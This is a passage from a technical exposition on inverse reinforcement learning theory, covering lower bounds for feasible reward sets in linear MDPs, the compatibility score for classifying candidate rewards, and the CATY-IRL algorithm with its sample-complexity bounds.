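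If the distance averages over equally likely states instead, one unseen state contributes only 1/S. The bound still holds, because the expert could do anything in the states the learner hasn't checked. Suppose two experts each have two actions, and they agree in the n states the learner has checked and disagree in all the others. Their feasible sets are 1 − n/S apart, so an estimate can be within ε of both only if n ≥ (1 − 2ε)S. With ε = 0.1, the learner has to check 80% of the states.

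The bound also applies to problems with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension, since both classes contain the linear MDPs. It therefore applies to problems with low Bellman eluder dimension, which generalises both measures.

### Assuming that similar states are alike

The basic difficulty is that the learner cannot infer with certainty what the expert does in one state from what it does in another. A natural remedy is to assume some smoothness, and Lazzati and colleagues try two such assumptions in the appendix to their 2024 paper.

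The first version requires the features of each action to change slowly from state to state:

‖φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a)‖ ≤ K‖s − s′‖

for some constant K. This has no effect on the lower bound. In the one-feature example, the features of each action are the same in every state, so the condition already holds. Smooth features guarantee that an action has similar Q-values in neighbouring states, but they don't guarantee that the expert will choose the same action in both.

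The second version makes the assumption about the expert:

‖φ(s, π(s)) − φ(s′, π(s′))‖ ≤ K‖s − s′‖,

where π(s) is the action that the expert takes in s. In neighbouring states, the expert must now choose actions with similar features, and so with similar rewards and consequences. This excludes the experts in the lower bound unless their states are far enough apart.

It also lets the learner infer actions it hasn't observed. Let g be slightly smaller than the smallest non-zero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. If the learner has queried s′, and s is within g/(2K) of s′, the expert's features in s must lie within g/2 of its known features in s′. Two actions in s with different features can't both be that close, since they would then be at most g apart. The learner can therefore identify the expert's action in s, apart from ties between actions with identical features.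 It can recover the whole policy at a given stage by querying enough states that every other state is within g/(2K) of one of them. The smallest number of states needed is called a covering number.

Covering numbers can be very large. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two actions, g is about 1.41, and if K = 10 the learner needs a query within about 0.07 of every state. That takes 8 queries if the states fill an interval of length 1. If they fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, it takes 8¹⁰ queries. That is about 1.07 billion, the same as the number of states in the system with 30 yes-or-no variables.

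But the learner needs far fewer queries. Once it has worked out the expert's action in s, it has the expert's exact features there, so it can use s as the starting point for the next state. If the state space has no gaps wider than g/(2K), repeating this from a single query recovers the expert's entire policy at that stage.

This is less impressive than it sounds because the assumption rules out so much. With the same two feature vectors, an expert in a state space without gaps could never change its action. A driver who keeps going until the stop line and then brakes would violate the condition. Lazzati and colleagues also find this repair unsatisfactory, because it assumes more than a linear MDP does and because the distance g can shrink to zero in infinite state spaces.

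### Knowing the expert's policy in advance

The lower bound counts only queries to the expert. If the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits at each stage, it only has to learn the transitions, and the linear structure does help with that. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm for this case.

The learner first explores the environment without any reward, in such a way that it can later plan accurately for whatever reward someone names. It then estimates the transitions by least squares. Let φ_k be the features of the state and action in the k-th exploration episode at stage h, and let s′_k be the state that followed. The algorithm computes Λ_h = I + Σ_k φ_k φ_kᵀ and predicts the average value of the next state as

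⟨φ(s, a), Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_k φ_k V(s′_k)⟩

for any value function V. Finally, it keeps every linear reward under which the expert's actions have the highest Q-values according to these predictions.

For any reward r in the true feasible set, we can construct a second reward r̂ by subtracting the predicted next value, instead of the true one, from each of r's optimal Q-values. In the estimated environment, r̂ has the same optimal Q-values that r has in the real one, so the expert's actions are still the best and r̂ belongs to the estimated set. The two rewards differ only by the error in predicting the next value. Since d weights determine the value function at each stage, the regression has to be accurate only for a d-dimensional family of functions, regardless of S. The same construction gives every reward in the estimated set a counterpart in the true one.

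The distance here is the total gap between two rewards that a policy would encounter over an episode, for whichever policy makes this largest. (A rescaling handles rewards with large weights.) Lazzati and colleagues state that the Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of episodes of order

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof also contains a second term, of order H⁶d^{9/2} log⁴(1/δ)/ε, which the theorem statement omits. This term matters less as ε shrinks, but for ordinary values it is much larger than the first. With d = H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants and the other logarithms, the first term is about 1.3 billion episodes and the second is about 25 trillion. Another exploration method gives a bound of order H⁶d³ log(1/δ)/ε², or about 300 billion episodes for the same values. None of these bounds depends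 on the number of states, but they can still require far too many episodes to be practical.

Knowing the expert's policy in every state is also a demanding condition. It might hold if the expert is a program that someone can run on any state, but it rules out learning from a human driver. Even with a program, the learner would have to compare the expert's action with the alternatives in every state it visits, which is a computation over the whole state space, although it no longer requires new samples.

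### Whether an infinite set can be an output

Lazzati and colleagues also object that the feasible set generally contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output all of them. They conclude that the set is only a theoretical tool. This objection is weaker than the lower bound, because an infinite set can have a short description. For example, two numbers describe all the weights from 0 to 1. For tabular problems, Kim and colleagues introduce one auxiliary variable per state, which lets them describe the feasible set of an optimal expert with one linear equation and SA linear inequalities, plus the limits on the rewards themselves. A solver can then search the set without listing its members.

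The difficulty depends on how long the description of the set is. In a linear MDP where the learner knows the expert's policy, there is one inequality on the Q-function weights for each visited state and each alternative action. Many of these may be redundant. In the one-feature example, the constant expert produces a million copies of θ ≥ 0. In the circle example none are redundant, because each state's inequality excludes some rewards that all the others allow, so an exact description of the constant expert's set takes S inequalities. An approximate description is far shorter. Together, the inequalities limit the length of u to about b, and keeping just 24 evenly spaced ones lets u exceed that limit by less than 1%.

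Another way to produce a finite output is to replace the set with one representative reward. For tabular problems, Lazzati and Metelli average the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set and derive a formula for the result. If the expert is optimal and never randomises, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. Computing this reward doesn't require listing the feasible rewards or estimating the transitions.

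The learner still has to see every state that the expert visits. The guarantee of exact recovery requires trajectories at least as long as the number of states, and the number of trajectories needed grows as 1/p, where p is the probability that a trajectory reaches the expert's least-visited state. But missing one state affects the average much less than it affects the set of linear rewards, because the learner gets the rewards wrong in that state only.

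## Scoring rewards by how well the expert does under them

The feasible set leaves out a reward under which the expert loses a millionth of the return, just as it leaves out one under which the expert does as badly as possible. Lazzati and colleagues propose keeping track of the size of the loss instead. They define the non-compatibility score of a reward r as

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r).

This score is the expert's shortfall under r. A score of zero means that the expert is optimal under r, so the rewards that score zero make up the feasible set. A higher score means that the reward fits worse. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so returns lie between −H and H, and no score can exceed 2H.

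### Muffin, cake and soup

The 2024 paper illustrates the score with an expert who chooses once among three dishes. The expert slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the vegetable soup, so the expert eats the muffin. The table gives the true reward and three candidates.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake reward | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
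| Soup reward | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swapped reward | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of the three candidates is in the feasible set, because under each of them some other dish has a higher reward than the muffin. But the cake reward only puts two nearly equal dishes in the wrong order, so it scores 0.01, while the soup reward reverses the expert's preferences and scores 2, the highest score possible for a single choice.

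The swapped reward is more troubling because it puts soup at the top and cake at the bottom, yet scores 0.01, the same as the cake reward. Anyone who used it to plan the expert's dinner would serve soup. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the tie is correct, because an expert who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about whether they prefer cake or soup. The exact feasible set has the same limitation. The reward (1, −1, 0.99), listed in the same order, also ranks soup far above cake, and it scores exactly zero. A low score therefore means a reward is consistent with what the expert did, which is much weaker than being close to the true reward.

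### Scores for other kinds of expert

If the expert's shortfall under the true reward lies between L and U, a good candidate should produce a shortfall in that range. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues score a reward by its distance from the range:

C_{L,U}(r) = min over x in [L, U] of |J*(r) − J^E(r) − x|.

Suppose we know that the muffin-eater falls short of the best possible return by between 0.1 and 0.5. The soup reward produces a shortfall of 2, which is 1.5 too much, so it scores 1.5. The cake reward produces a shortfall of 0.01, which is 0.09 too little, so it scores 0.09. The reward (0.7, 1, −1) produces a shortfall of 0.3 and scores zero. Setting L = U = 0 gives back the original score.

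The same paper suggests two further variants. If the expert has demonstrated the same goal in several environments, the learner can score a reward in each environment and judge the reward by its largest score. If the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its choices, as a softmax expert does, the learner can include the bonus in both J* and J^E.

The entropy version behaves differently from the original. For a single choice, the highest value any policy can achieve is the logarithm of the sum of e^r over the actions. An expert who always eats the muffin earns no entropy bonus, so the zero reward scores log 3, or about 1.10. The best-fitting reward between −1 and 1 is (1, −1, −1), which still scores about 0.24 because a softmax expert with that reward would sometimes eat something else. No reward within the bounds explains this expert exactly, so the feasible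 set is empty, but the score can still rank the candidate rewards.

### Accepting and rejecting rewards

In reward classification, as Lazzati and colleagues define it, an algorithm receives one candidate reward at a time and accepts it if its score is at most a chosen threshold Δ ≥ 0. The algorithm therefore never has to output an infinite set of rewards. The user can also restrict the candidates in advance, for instance to linear rewards or to a few hand-written by an engineer.

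Write R_Δ for the set of rewards with a score of at most Δ. These sets are nested. If Δ is smaller than Δ′, then

R_0 ⊆ R_Δ ⊆ R_Δ′ ⊆ R_{2H},

where R_0 is the feasible set and R_{2H} contains every reward. With Δ = 0.05, the muffin example accepts everything except the soup reward. In the road example, where the driver takes the motorway, the exact set covers 50% of the square of possible rewards, and Δ = 0.1 raises this to about 55%.

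### From accurate scores to reliable decisions

A learner doesn't know the true scores and has to work with estimates, which we write as Ĉ(r). The PAC requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(r) − Ĉ(r)| ≤ ε for every candidate r at once.

The requirement covers all candidate rewards at once, so a user can think of a new candidate after the learner has finished collecting data and still rely on its score.

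The requirement applies to the scores rather than the decisions to accept or reject rewards, because no finite amount of data can guarantee the right decision for every reward. The learner should accept a reward that scores exactly Δ and reject one that scores slightly more, but it cannot reliably distinguish the two.

However, it can control which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose it accepts every reward whose estimated score is at most some cut-off, and let R̂ be the set of accepted rewards.

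- With the cut-off Δ − ε, an accepted reward has a true score of at most (Δ − ε) + ε = Δ, so there are no false acceptances. Every reward with a true score of at most Δ − 2ε has an estimate of at most Δ − ε, so the learner accepts it. Hence R_{Δ−2ε} ⊆ R̂ ⊆ R_Δ.
- With the cut-off Δ + ε, a reward that truly belongs in R_Δ has an estimate of at most Δ + ε, so there are no false rejections. An accepted reward has a true score of at most Δ + 2ε. Hence R_Δ ⊆ R̂ ⊆ R_{Δ+2ε}.

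For example, let Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. A cut-off of 0.08 excludes every reward that scores above 0.1, but may also exclude some that score between 0.06 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.12 includes every reward that scores up to 0.1, but may also include some that score between 0.1 and 0.14. A cut-off of Δ itself can lead to both kinds of mistake, but only for rewards that score between 0.08 and 0.12.

At Δ = 0, a cut-off of ε accepts every feasible reward and no reward that scores above 2ε. To avoid all false acceptances, the learner would have to use a cut-off of −ε. It might still accept some rewards, because estimated scores can be negative, but the guarantee doesn't rule out rejecting every reward. Scoring therefore lets the learner give a useful answer without identifying the exactly feasible rewards, which remains difficult.

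### Why one unseen state no longer matters

The impossibility proof compared the constant expert with an expert who deviates in one of S states. Their feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, but their scores are almost the same. The 2025 paper computes these scores in its proof about imperfect experts, and under a feature weight θ they differ by |θ|/S. With a million states, a learner that cannot tell the experts apart can report the scores for either one and be wrong by at most a millionth.

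This holds beyond the one-feature example. J*(r) depends on the environment and the reward but not on the expert, so replacing one expert with another changes the score only through J^E(r). If the two experts have occupancy measures d and d′, the change is

|Σ (d_h(s, a) − d′_h(s, a)) r_h(s, a)| ≤ Σ |d_h(s, a) − d′_h(s, a)|,

because no reward is larger than 1 in size. Experts who behave similarly therefore give similar scores to every reward, whereas their feasible sets can be far apart.

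It also means the learner can estimate scores by sampling. In the one-feature example, the share of states in which the expert takes a₂ determines every score. However many states there are, 185 demonstrations from random starting states are enough to estimate all the scores to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

In this example the learner knows J*(r) without exploring. In general it must also estimate J*(r), which the algorithm CATY-IRL does with reward-free exploration.

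When the expert is known to be imperfect, the score also softens the sharp lower boundary of the exact set. In the earlier example with L = 0.1, changing the expert's action in one of a million states removed θ = 1 from the exact set, but it raises the score of θ = 1 only from zero to 0.000001.

### Accepted sets are convex

The optimal-expert score has a convenient shape, which follows from a short calculation. For any fixed policy π, the return J^π(r) is linear in the reward, because it is a weighted sum of the entries of r. J*(r) is the largest of these linear functions, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Subtracting J^E(r), which is linear, leaves it convex. So for any two rewards r and r′ and any w between 0 and 1,

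C(wr + (1 − w)r′) ≤ wC(r) + (1 − w)C(r′).

If two rewards each score at most Δ, every weighted average of them does too, so R_Δ is convex. It stays convex if the candidates are restricted to linear rewards, because averages of linear rewards are linear.

Averaging rewards can even improve the score. The average of the cake reward and the swapped reward is (0.99, 0, 0), which scores zero. Their errors about cake and soup cancel, leaving the muffin's high value, which both rewards get nearly right.

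For tabular problems, the accepted set is a polytope, a region with finitely many flat faces. Kim and colleagues' description of the exact set includes an equation requiring the expert's return to match the optimum. They obtain the accepted set by replacing that equation with an inequality that lets the return fall short by a specified amount.

Convexity can fail when the expert's shortfall has a positive lower limit. Take L = 0.5 and U = 1, and suppose the expert again eats the muffin. The rewards (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5) each produce a shortfall of 0.5 and score zero, but their average is the zero reward, which produces no shortfall and scores 0.5. If Δ is at least L, the lower limit no longer excludes any rewards, so this problem disappears.

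### Learning the enlarged set

Lazzati and colleagues describe the move from R_0 to R_Δ as a concession made to learn efficiently. A second calculation shows that the move also allows a guarantee that was impossible for the exact set, a small Hausdorff distance between the learned set and the true one. The calculation applies the earlier rescaling argument for imperfect experts to the cut-offs above, since R_Δ is the set R(0, U) with U = Δ.

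With the cut-off Δ + ε, the learned set R̂ contains all of R_Δ, and every reward in it scores at most Δ + 2ε. Shrinking such a reward by the factor Δ/(Δ + 2ε) shrinks its score by the same factor and so puts it in R_Δ. The Hausdorff distance between R̂ and R_Δ is therefore at most

1 − Δ/(Δ + 2ε) = 2ε/(Δ + 2ε).

The argument works only if the candidates include scaled-down copies of each reward, so it applies to the set of all bounded rewards or all bounded linear rewards, but not to a short list.

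For a fixed Δ above zero, the bound goes to zero as the scores become more accurate. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.04 for Δ = 0.5, about 0.17 for Δ = 0.1 and about 0.67 for Δ = 0.01. At Δ = 0 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because every reward is within 1 of the zero reward.

We can't improve the bound in general. Let Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the expert in the one-feature example takes a₂ in 12% of the states. Weight 1 then scores 0.12, while the largest weight that scores at most Δ is 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83. A learner that accepts weight 1 is within its guarantee but is about 0.17 away from the true set, as the formula allows.

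To learn R_Δ to within 0.1 when Δ = 0.1, the learner needs ε to be about 0.0056. If the number of samples grows as 1/ε², this takes 324 times as many samples as estimating the scores to within 0.1.

Kim and colleagues prove a related result about the exact set in tabular problems. If the highest score in a sequence of learned sets goes to zero, every reward in those sets ends up close to some feasible reward. But the scores may need to be extremely accurate before this helps. When the expert deviates in one of a million states, weight 1 scores only a millionth but is still at distance 1 from the only feasible weight.

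The rescaling argument also fails when the expert has a positive lower limit L and Δ is smaller than L. A learner can reduce the expert's shortfall by shrinking a reward, but it can't always increase the shortfall by enlarging one, because rewards must stay between −1 and 1. The scores are as easy to estimate as before, but the accepted set has the same kind of sharp boundary as the exact set, at a shortfall of L − Δ instead of L.

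### Scale and normalisation

The property that makes the enlarged set learnable is also the score's main drawback, because any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down far enough. The soup reward scores 2. Multiplying it by 0.005 gives (−0.005, −0.005, 0.005), which has the same wrong preferences but scores 0.01, as the cake reward does.

A reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that doubling a reward doubles its score, even though the two rewards express the same preferences and so should be equally compatible with the expert. Lazzati and colleagues reply that rewards can mean two things. Some agents receive numerical feedback from their environment, so the scale of the reward is a fact about the problem. For other agents, a reward is only a way to write down preferences, and "within 0.01 of optimal" has no fixed meaning because rescaling the reward changes the 0.01. They treat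 the IRL expert as the first kind of agent but concede that the learner doesn't know the reward's scale. They conclude that people should compare scores only between rewards on the same scale.

That rule is sensible, but it leaves someone to choose the scale. An obvious way to avoid the choice is to use a ratio, and the paper considers

F(r) = J^E(r)/J*(r)

for non-negative rewards, where higher values are better. Rescaling the reward leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant does not. Under the reward (0, 0.01, 0), the muffin-eater achieves none of the best possible return, so the ratio is 0. Adding 0.99 to every dish gives (0.99, 1, 0.99), and the ratio jumps to 0.99, although the preferences are the same. The difference J* − J^E has the opposite weakness, since constants cancel but the scale doesn't.

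Lazzati and colleagues show that a measure based on these two returns alone cannot ignore both shifts and rescaling and still indicate how suboptimal the expert is. Subtracting J^E from both returns and then dividing both by J* − J^E turns every pair with J* greater than J^E into (1, 0), so a measure that ignores both changes must give all such pairs the same value. Lazzati and colleagues prefer the difference, J* − J^E, because most reinforcement learning theory uses it and it is easier to analyse.

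The proof leaves open the use of a third return. Let J_min(r) be the return of the worst possible policy, and divide the score by the full range:

(J*(r) − J^E(r)) / (J*(r) − J_min(r)).

This ratio does not change when the reward is shifted or rescaled. The cake reward scores 0.005, and the soup reward scores 1 however much we scale it down. Estimating J_min needs no new kind of exploration, because the worst policy for r is the best policy for −r. But the ratio is undefined when all policies have the same return, and it is hard to estimate when their returns are nearly the same. The sets of accepted rewards may also no longer be convex, because the allowed shortfall now varies with the reward.

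Kim and colleagues fix the scale differently, by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This prevents anyone from shrinking a reward, but not from diluting it with a constant. Consider the reward (0, 0, 1), which puts all the reward on the soup and scores 1. Mixing 1% of it with 99% of the constant reward gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), which still sums to 1 but scores only 0.01.

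The normalisation also makes thresholds very small, because the average reward is one divided by the number of pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out more rewards if its declared shortfall is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends in other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 1,000 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time in others, its declared shortfall has to be below 0.0002 to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows how much the meaning of a threshold depends on the normalisation.

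### The zero reward and the choice of threshold

Constant rewards, including the zero reward, score zero, so they pass at every threshold. Lazzati and colleagues accept this and say that their framework has the same limits as the feasible set. Accepting constant rewards is correct when the task is to check a reward, because they don't contradict anything the expert did. It becomes a problem only when someone has to choose a reward from the accepted set. If the expert's shortfall is known to be at least L, the zero reward scores L and is rejected when the threshold Δ is below L. The entropy version can also reject it, but only by assuming that the expert's randomness reflects how strongly it prefers one action to another.

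The threshold Δ has no principled value. The authors suggest raising it to allow for noisy demonstrations, an imperfect expert or uncertainty about L and U. They also point out that estimating the scores doesn't depend on Δ, so a user can try several thresholds on the same data. A user could also report the score without applying a threshold.

If the expert falls at most U short of optimal under the true reward, setting Δ = U is enough to keep the true reward in the set. Kim and colleagues use each demonstrator's declared shortfall in this way. But U has to be in the units of the true reward, whose scale is unknown, so being told that a driver is "95% as good as the best" is not enough to set Δ.

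Even with a small threshold, a reward that is seriously wrong about rare events can pass, because the score is an average over episodes. Suppose a driver meets a pedestrian in one episode out of 10,000 and always brakes. Under a reward that makes driving on worth 1 more than braking, the driver loses only 0.0001 per episode on average by braking, so the reward passes with Δ = 0.001. The exact feasible set would exclude it. Ignoring rare states makes the score learnable in large problems, so this weakness is hard to fix. A user who cares about particular situations has to test them separately, for instance by scoring the reward on episodes that start in them.

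### Checking a reward and finding one

Classification checks a candidate reward that someone else supplies. Lazzati and colleagues defend this by arguing that people often want to know whether a reward they have designed or computed represents an expert's preferences. They add that even an algorithm that could output the feasible set would not give an efficient way to search it for particular rewards.

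An engineer with five hand-written rewards may only need to score each one. Someone with no candidates cannot score every possible reward. A linear reward with 10 features at each of 10 stages has 100 weights, and trying only 20 values for each weight gives 20¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Convexity makes the search much easier than one would expect from this number. To score a reward, the learner can plan the best policy for it. The learner can then compare that policy's occupancy measure with the expert's, and lower the score by reducing the reward where the planned policy goes more often and raising it where the expert goes more often. In the muffin example, the best policy for the cake reward eats cake, so the learner lowers the reward for cake and raises the reward for the muffin. Moving each by just 0.005 brings the score to zero.

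Because the score is convex, repeating such steps with suitable step sizes approaches the lowest possible score, which is zero. But the zero reward also scores zero, and finding it requires no data. The hard part is finding an accepted reward that is also informative, which requires a further criterion, in addition to the score, for choosing among the accepted rewards.

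## An algorithm for classifying rewards and what it costs

To score a candidate reward, a learner needs the expert's return under that reward and the highest return any policy could achieve. Recordings of the expert give the first number but usually not the second, because they rarely show what other actions would have led to. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate the two numbers from separate data. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (from "compatibility"), works as follows.

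1. The learner explores the environment without any reward and records the states it visits, the actions it takes and the states that follow.
2. Someone names a candidate reward r. The learner adds up r along each of the expert's trajectories and averages the totals, which gives an estimate Ĵ^E(r) of the expert's return.
3. The learner plans for r using only the exploration data, which gives an estimate Ĵ*(r) of the best possible return.
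4. It subtracts one from the other to get the estimated score, Ĉ(r) = Ĵ*(r) − Ĵ^E(r).
5. It accepts r if the estimated score is at most the chosen cut-off.

The learner can repeat steps 2 to 5 for as many candidates as it likes without collecting more data.

Suppose that episodes have 10 stages and that, under one candidate reward, the expert's trajectories have an average return of 6.2, while the planner's estimate of the best return is 6.9. The estimated score is the difference, 0.7. If the scores are accurate to within ε = 0.5, the true score lies between 0.2 and 1.2.

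The guarantee follows from two smaller ones. Suppose that each of the two estimates is within ε/2 of the truth, for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The chance that either fails is then at most δ, and when neither fails,

|C(r) − Ĉ(r)| ≤ |J*(r) − Ĵ*(r)| + |J^E(r) − Ĵ^E(r)| ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The same data are enough when the expert's shortfall is known to lie between L and U, because an error of 0.1 in the estimated shortfall changes the score by at most 0.1.

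The error can be split unequally. If demonstrations are hard to collect and exploration is easy, the learner could allow an error of 0.9ε in the expert's return and 0.1ε in the best return. The numbers of demonstrations and exploration episodes both grow as one over the square of the allowed error, so the learner would need about 31% as many demonstrations as with an equal split, but 25 times as many exploration episodes.

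### How many demonstrations it needs

For a reward that someone fixes before looking at the demonstrations, the number needed doesn't depend on the environment's size at all. The total reward along a trajectory lies between −H and H, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. For M such rewards, the learner needs

(8H²/ε²) · ln(4M/δ)

demonstrations. (Lazzati and colleagues have 2 in place of 8, which would be right for rewards between 0 and 1.) With H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, an engineer with five hand-written rewards needs about 19,000 demonstrations, and one with 500 needs about 34,000.

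It is much harder to guarantee accuracy for every possible reward. Suppose the states are continuous and the expert never visits the same one twice. A reward could be 1 for exactly the state-action pairs in the demonstrations and −1 for everything else. The demonstrations would then have an average return of H, but the expert's true return would be −H. Collecting more demonstrations only changes which reward causes the problem. Tuning a reward on a set of demonstrations and then scoring it on the same set carries a milder version of this risk. Avoiding it requires either a guarantee that covers the whole family of rewards searched or fresh demonstrations for the final score.

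Such a guarantee is possible in a tabular problem. The error in the expert's return is linear in the reward, so it is largest for a reward whose entries are all −1 or 1. There are 2^(SAH) such rewards, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of this count, which gives a bound of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε². Linear rewards have d weights per stage instead of SA separate entries, and the bound becomes H³d log(1/δ)/ε², regardless of the number of states.

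A more direct argument removes a factor of H from the bound in the linear case. With n demonstrations, the average feature vector at each stage is typically within about 1/√n of its true value. The reward weights at that stage have length at most √d, so the error in the expected reward is at most about √(d/n) per stage and H√(d/n) over an episode. Keeping the episode error below ε/2 takes on the order of H²d/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithms. For d = 20 and the values above, this reduces the requirement from about 240,000 demonstrations to about 24,000, ignoring constants. The same idea removes a factor of H from the tabular bound.

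### Exploring before anyone names a reward

Estimating the best possible return takes the most data. A robot that explores a building in search of the kitchen will learn little about the basement, so it won't be able to score a reward that depends on the basement. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner first explores without a reward and must then be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given. In a tabular problem, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

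CATY-IRL uses a later tabular method, RF-Express, which reduces H⁵ to H³. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from the exploration data. Given a candidate reward, it then computes the best return in the estimated environment by working backwards from the last stage.

This can't work when there are too many states to list. For linear MDPs, CATY-IRL instead uses RFLin, an algorithm from Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*. RFLin keeps track of which directions in feature space it has observed rather than which states it has visited. If φ_k are the features it observed at a stage in episode k, it computes

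Λ = I + Σ_k φ_k φ_kᵀ,

and its uncertainty about a state-action pair with features φ is

u(φ) = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

Suppose there are two features, and the learner has seen (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) never. Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the uncertainty is 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A state the learner has never visited also has low uncertainty if its features are close to (1, 0).

To reduce the uncertainty, RFLin creates an artificial reward for reaching poorly covered directions, one stage at a time. At the chosen stage, an action's reward is 1 if its squared uncertainty u(φ)² is above some tolerance γ², and u(φ)²/γ² if it is below. Actions at all other stages have zero reward. RFLin then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. As data accumulate in one direction, the reward for that direction falls and the algorithm explores others.

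Some directions are hard to reach under any policy, and RFLin explores them less thoroughly. After each round, it sets aside the directions it has explored well enough. No policy reaches the directions left in round i with probability greater than about 2^(−i). RFLin allows an uncertainty proportional to 2^i in these directions, so the probability of reaching them times the uncertainty stays about the same from round to round.

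This greatly reduces the exploration needed. If even the best policy reaches a direction only once in 1,000 episodes, that direction can have 1,000 times the uncertainty of an easily reached one, so it needs only a millionth as many observations. Each observation takes 1,000 times as many episodes, so the direction needs only a thousandth as many episodes overall. Learning the feasible set doesn't allow this reduction, because what the expert does in a rarely reached state can change the set completely.

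### Planning with an optimistic estimate

When someone names a reward, RFLin works backwards from the last stage. At each stage it fits a weight vector w by least squares, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does, and sets

Q(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ + β · u(φ(s, a)),

capped at H, and takes the largest Q-value in each state as that state's value. The factor β is of order H√d, up to logarithms. (Wagenmaker and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the learner first has to shift and halve a reward that lies between −1 and 1. This affects only the constants.)

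The uncertainty bonus makes the estimate optimistic. With high probability, the value V̂ that it gives the initial state is at least J*(r). It also exceeds the true return of the policy that the planner finds by at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses along the way, which the exploration has made small. Writing π̂ for this policy, we have

J^π̂(r) ≤ J*(r) ≤ V̂ ≤ J^π̂(r) + ε/2.

RFLin computes V̂ only as a step towards finding π̂, but CATY-IRL needs V̂ itself. The inequalities show that V̂ is within ε/2 of the best return.

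The inequalities also show that V̂ is never below J*(r), a fact CATY-IRL doesn't use. If exploration guarantees only that V̂ exceeds J*(r) by at most ε, then V̂ − ε/2 is within ε/2 of J*(r). The learner can therefore explore to accuracy ε instead of ε/2, which takes about a quarter as many episodes when the number of episodes grows as 1/ε².

Treating the stages one at a time also allows a smaller bonus, because the value estimate for the next stage comes from different data than the regression that uses it. This reduces β by a factor of √d and hence the number of episodes by a factor of d. Earlier methods for linear MDPs needed a number of episodes that grew as d³, while RFLin's grows as d² when ε is small.

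### The bounds

The table gives the order of each bound in the 2025 paper, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. M is the number of candidate rewards when they form a short list.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, any reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Tabular, linear rewards | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
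| Tabular, short list of rewards | H² log(M/δ)/ε² | H³SA · M log(M/δ)/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

Making only the rewards linear reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of exploration, because the learner still has to estimate a full table of transitions. Both stop depending on the number of states only when the transitions are linear too.

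Take H = 10, d = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Scores can be as high as 20, so this ε allows an error of 2.5% of the range. The linear bound comes to

10⁵ × 20 × (20 + 3)/0.25 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ episodes.

For a tabular problem with a million states and ten actions, the corresponding figure is about 4 × 10¹⁶, more than 200 million times as large.

The linear figure is too low because it omits the second term in the full bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues, d^(9/2)H⁶ log⁴(1/δ)/ε, which also appeared in the method for an expert whose policy is known. Here that term is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or 1.4 × 10¹² without the logarithm, which is thousands of times the first term in either case. The term arises because the reinforcement learning algorithm that steers the exploration has to learn how to reach each direction before it can collect data there. The first term is larger only when ε is below about one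 millionth, and both terms are enormous by then.

For ordinary accuracies, the older exploration method again has the smaller bound, H⁶d³ log(1/δ)/ε², which gives about 10¹¹ episodes in this example. This is about 400,000 times fewer than the tabular figure.

With a short list of candidate rewards, even tabular exploration needs far fewer episodes. The learner can explore once for each reward, using an algorithm that knows the reward and concentrates on the parts of the environment that matter for it. For five rewards and a million states, this reduces the number of episodes from 4 × 10¹⁶ to about 9 × 10¹¹. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the learner doesn't need to explore separately for each reward. If the number of rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, its method needs about H³SA/ε² episodes in total, or 4 × 10¹⁰ here. The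 method returns a nearly optimal policy for each reward rather than a value, but the learner can estimate the value by running each policy for a number of episodes that doesn't depend on S.

### What no tabular algorithm can avoid

In the tabular case Lazzati and colleagues prove that a better algorithm could not do much better. Any algorithm that estimates the score of every reward to within ε needs, on some problem, a number of exploration episodes of at least order

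H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

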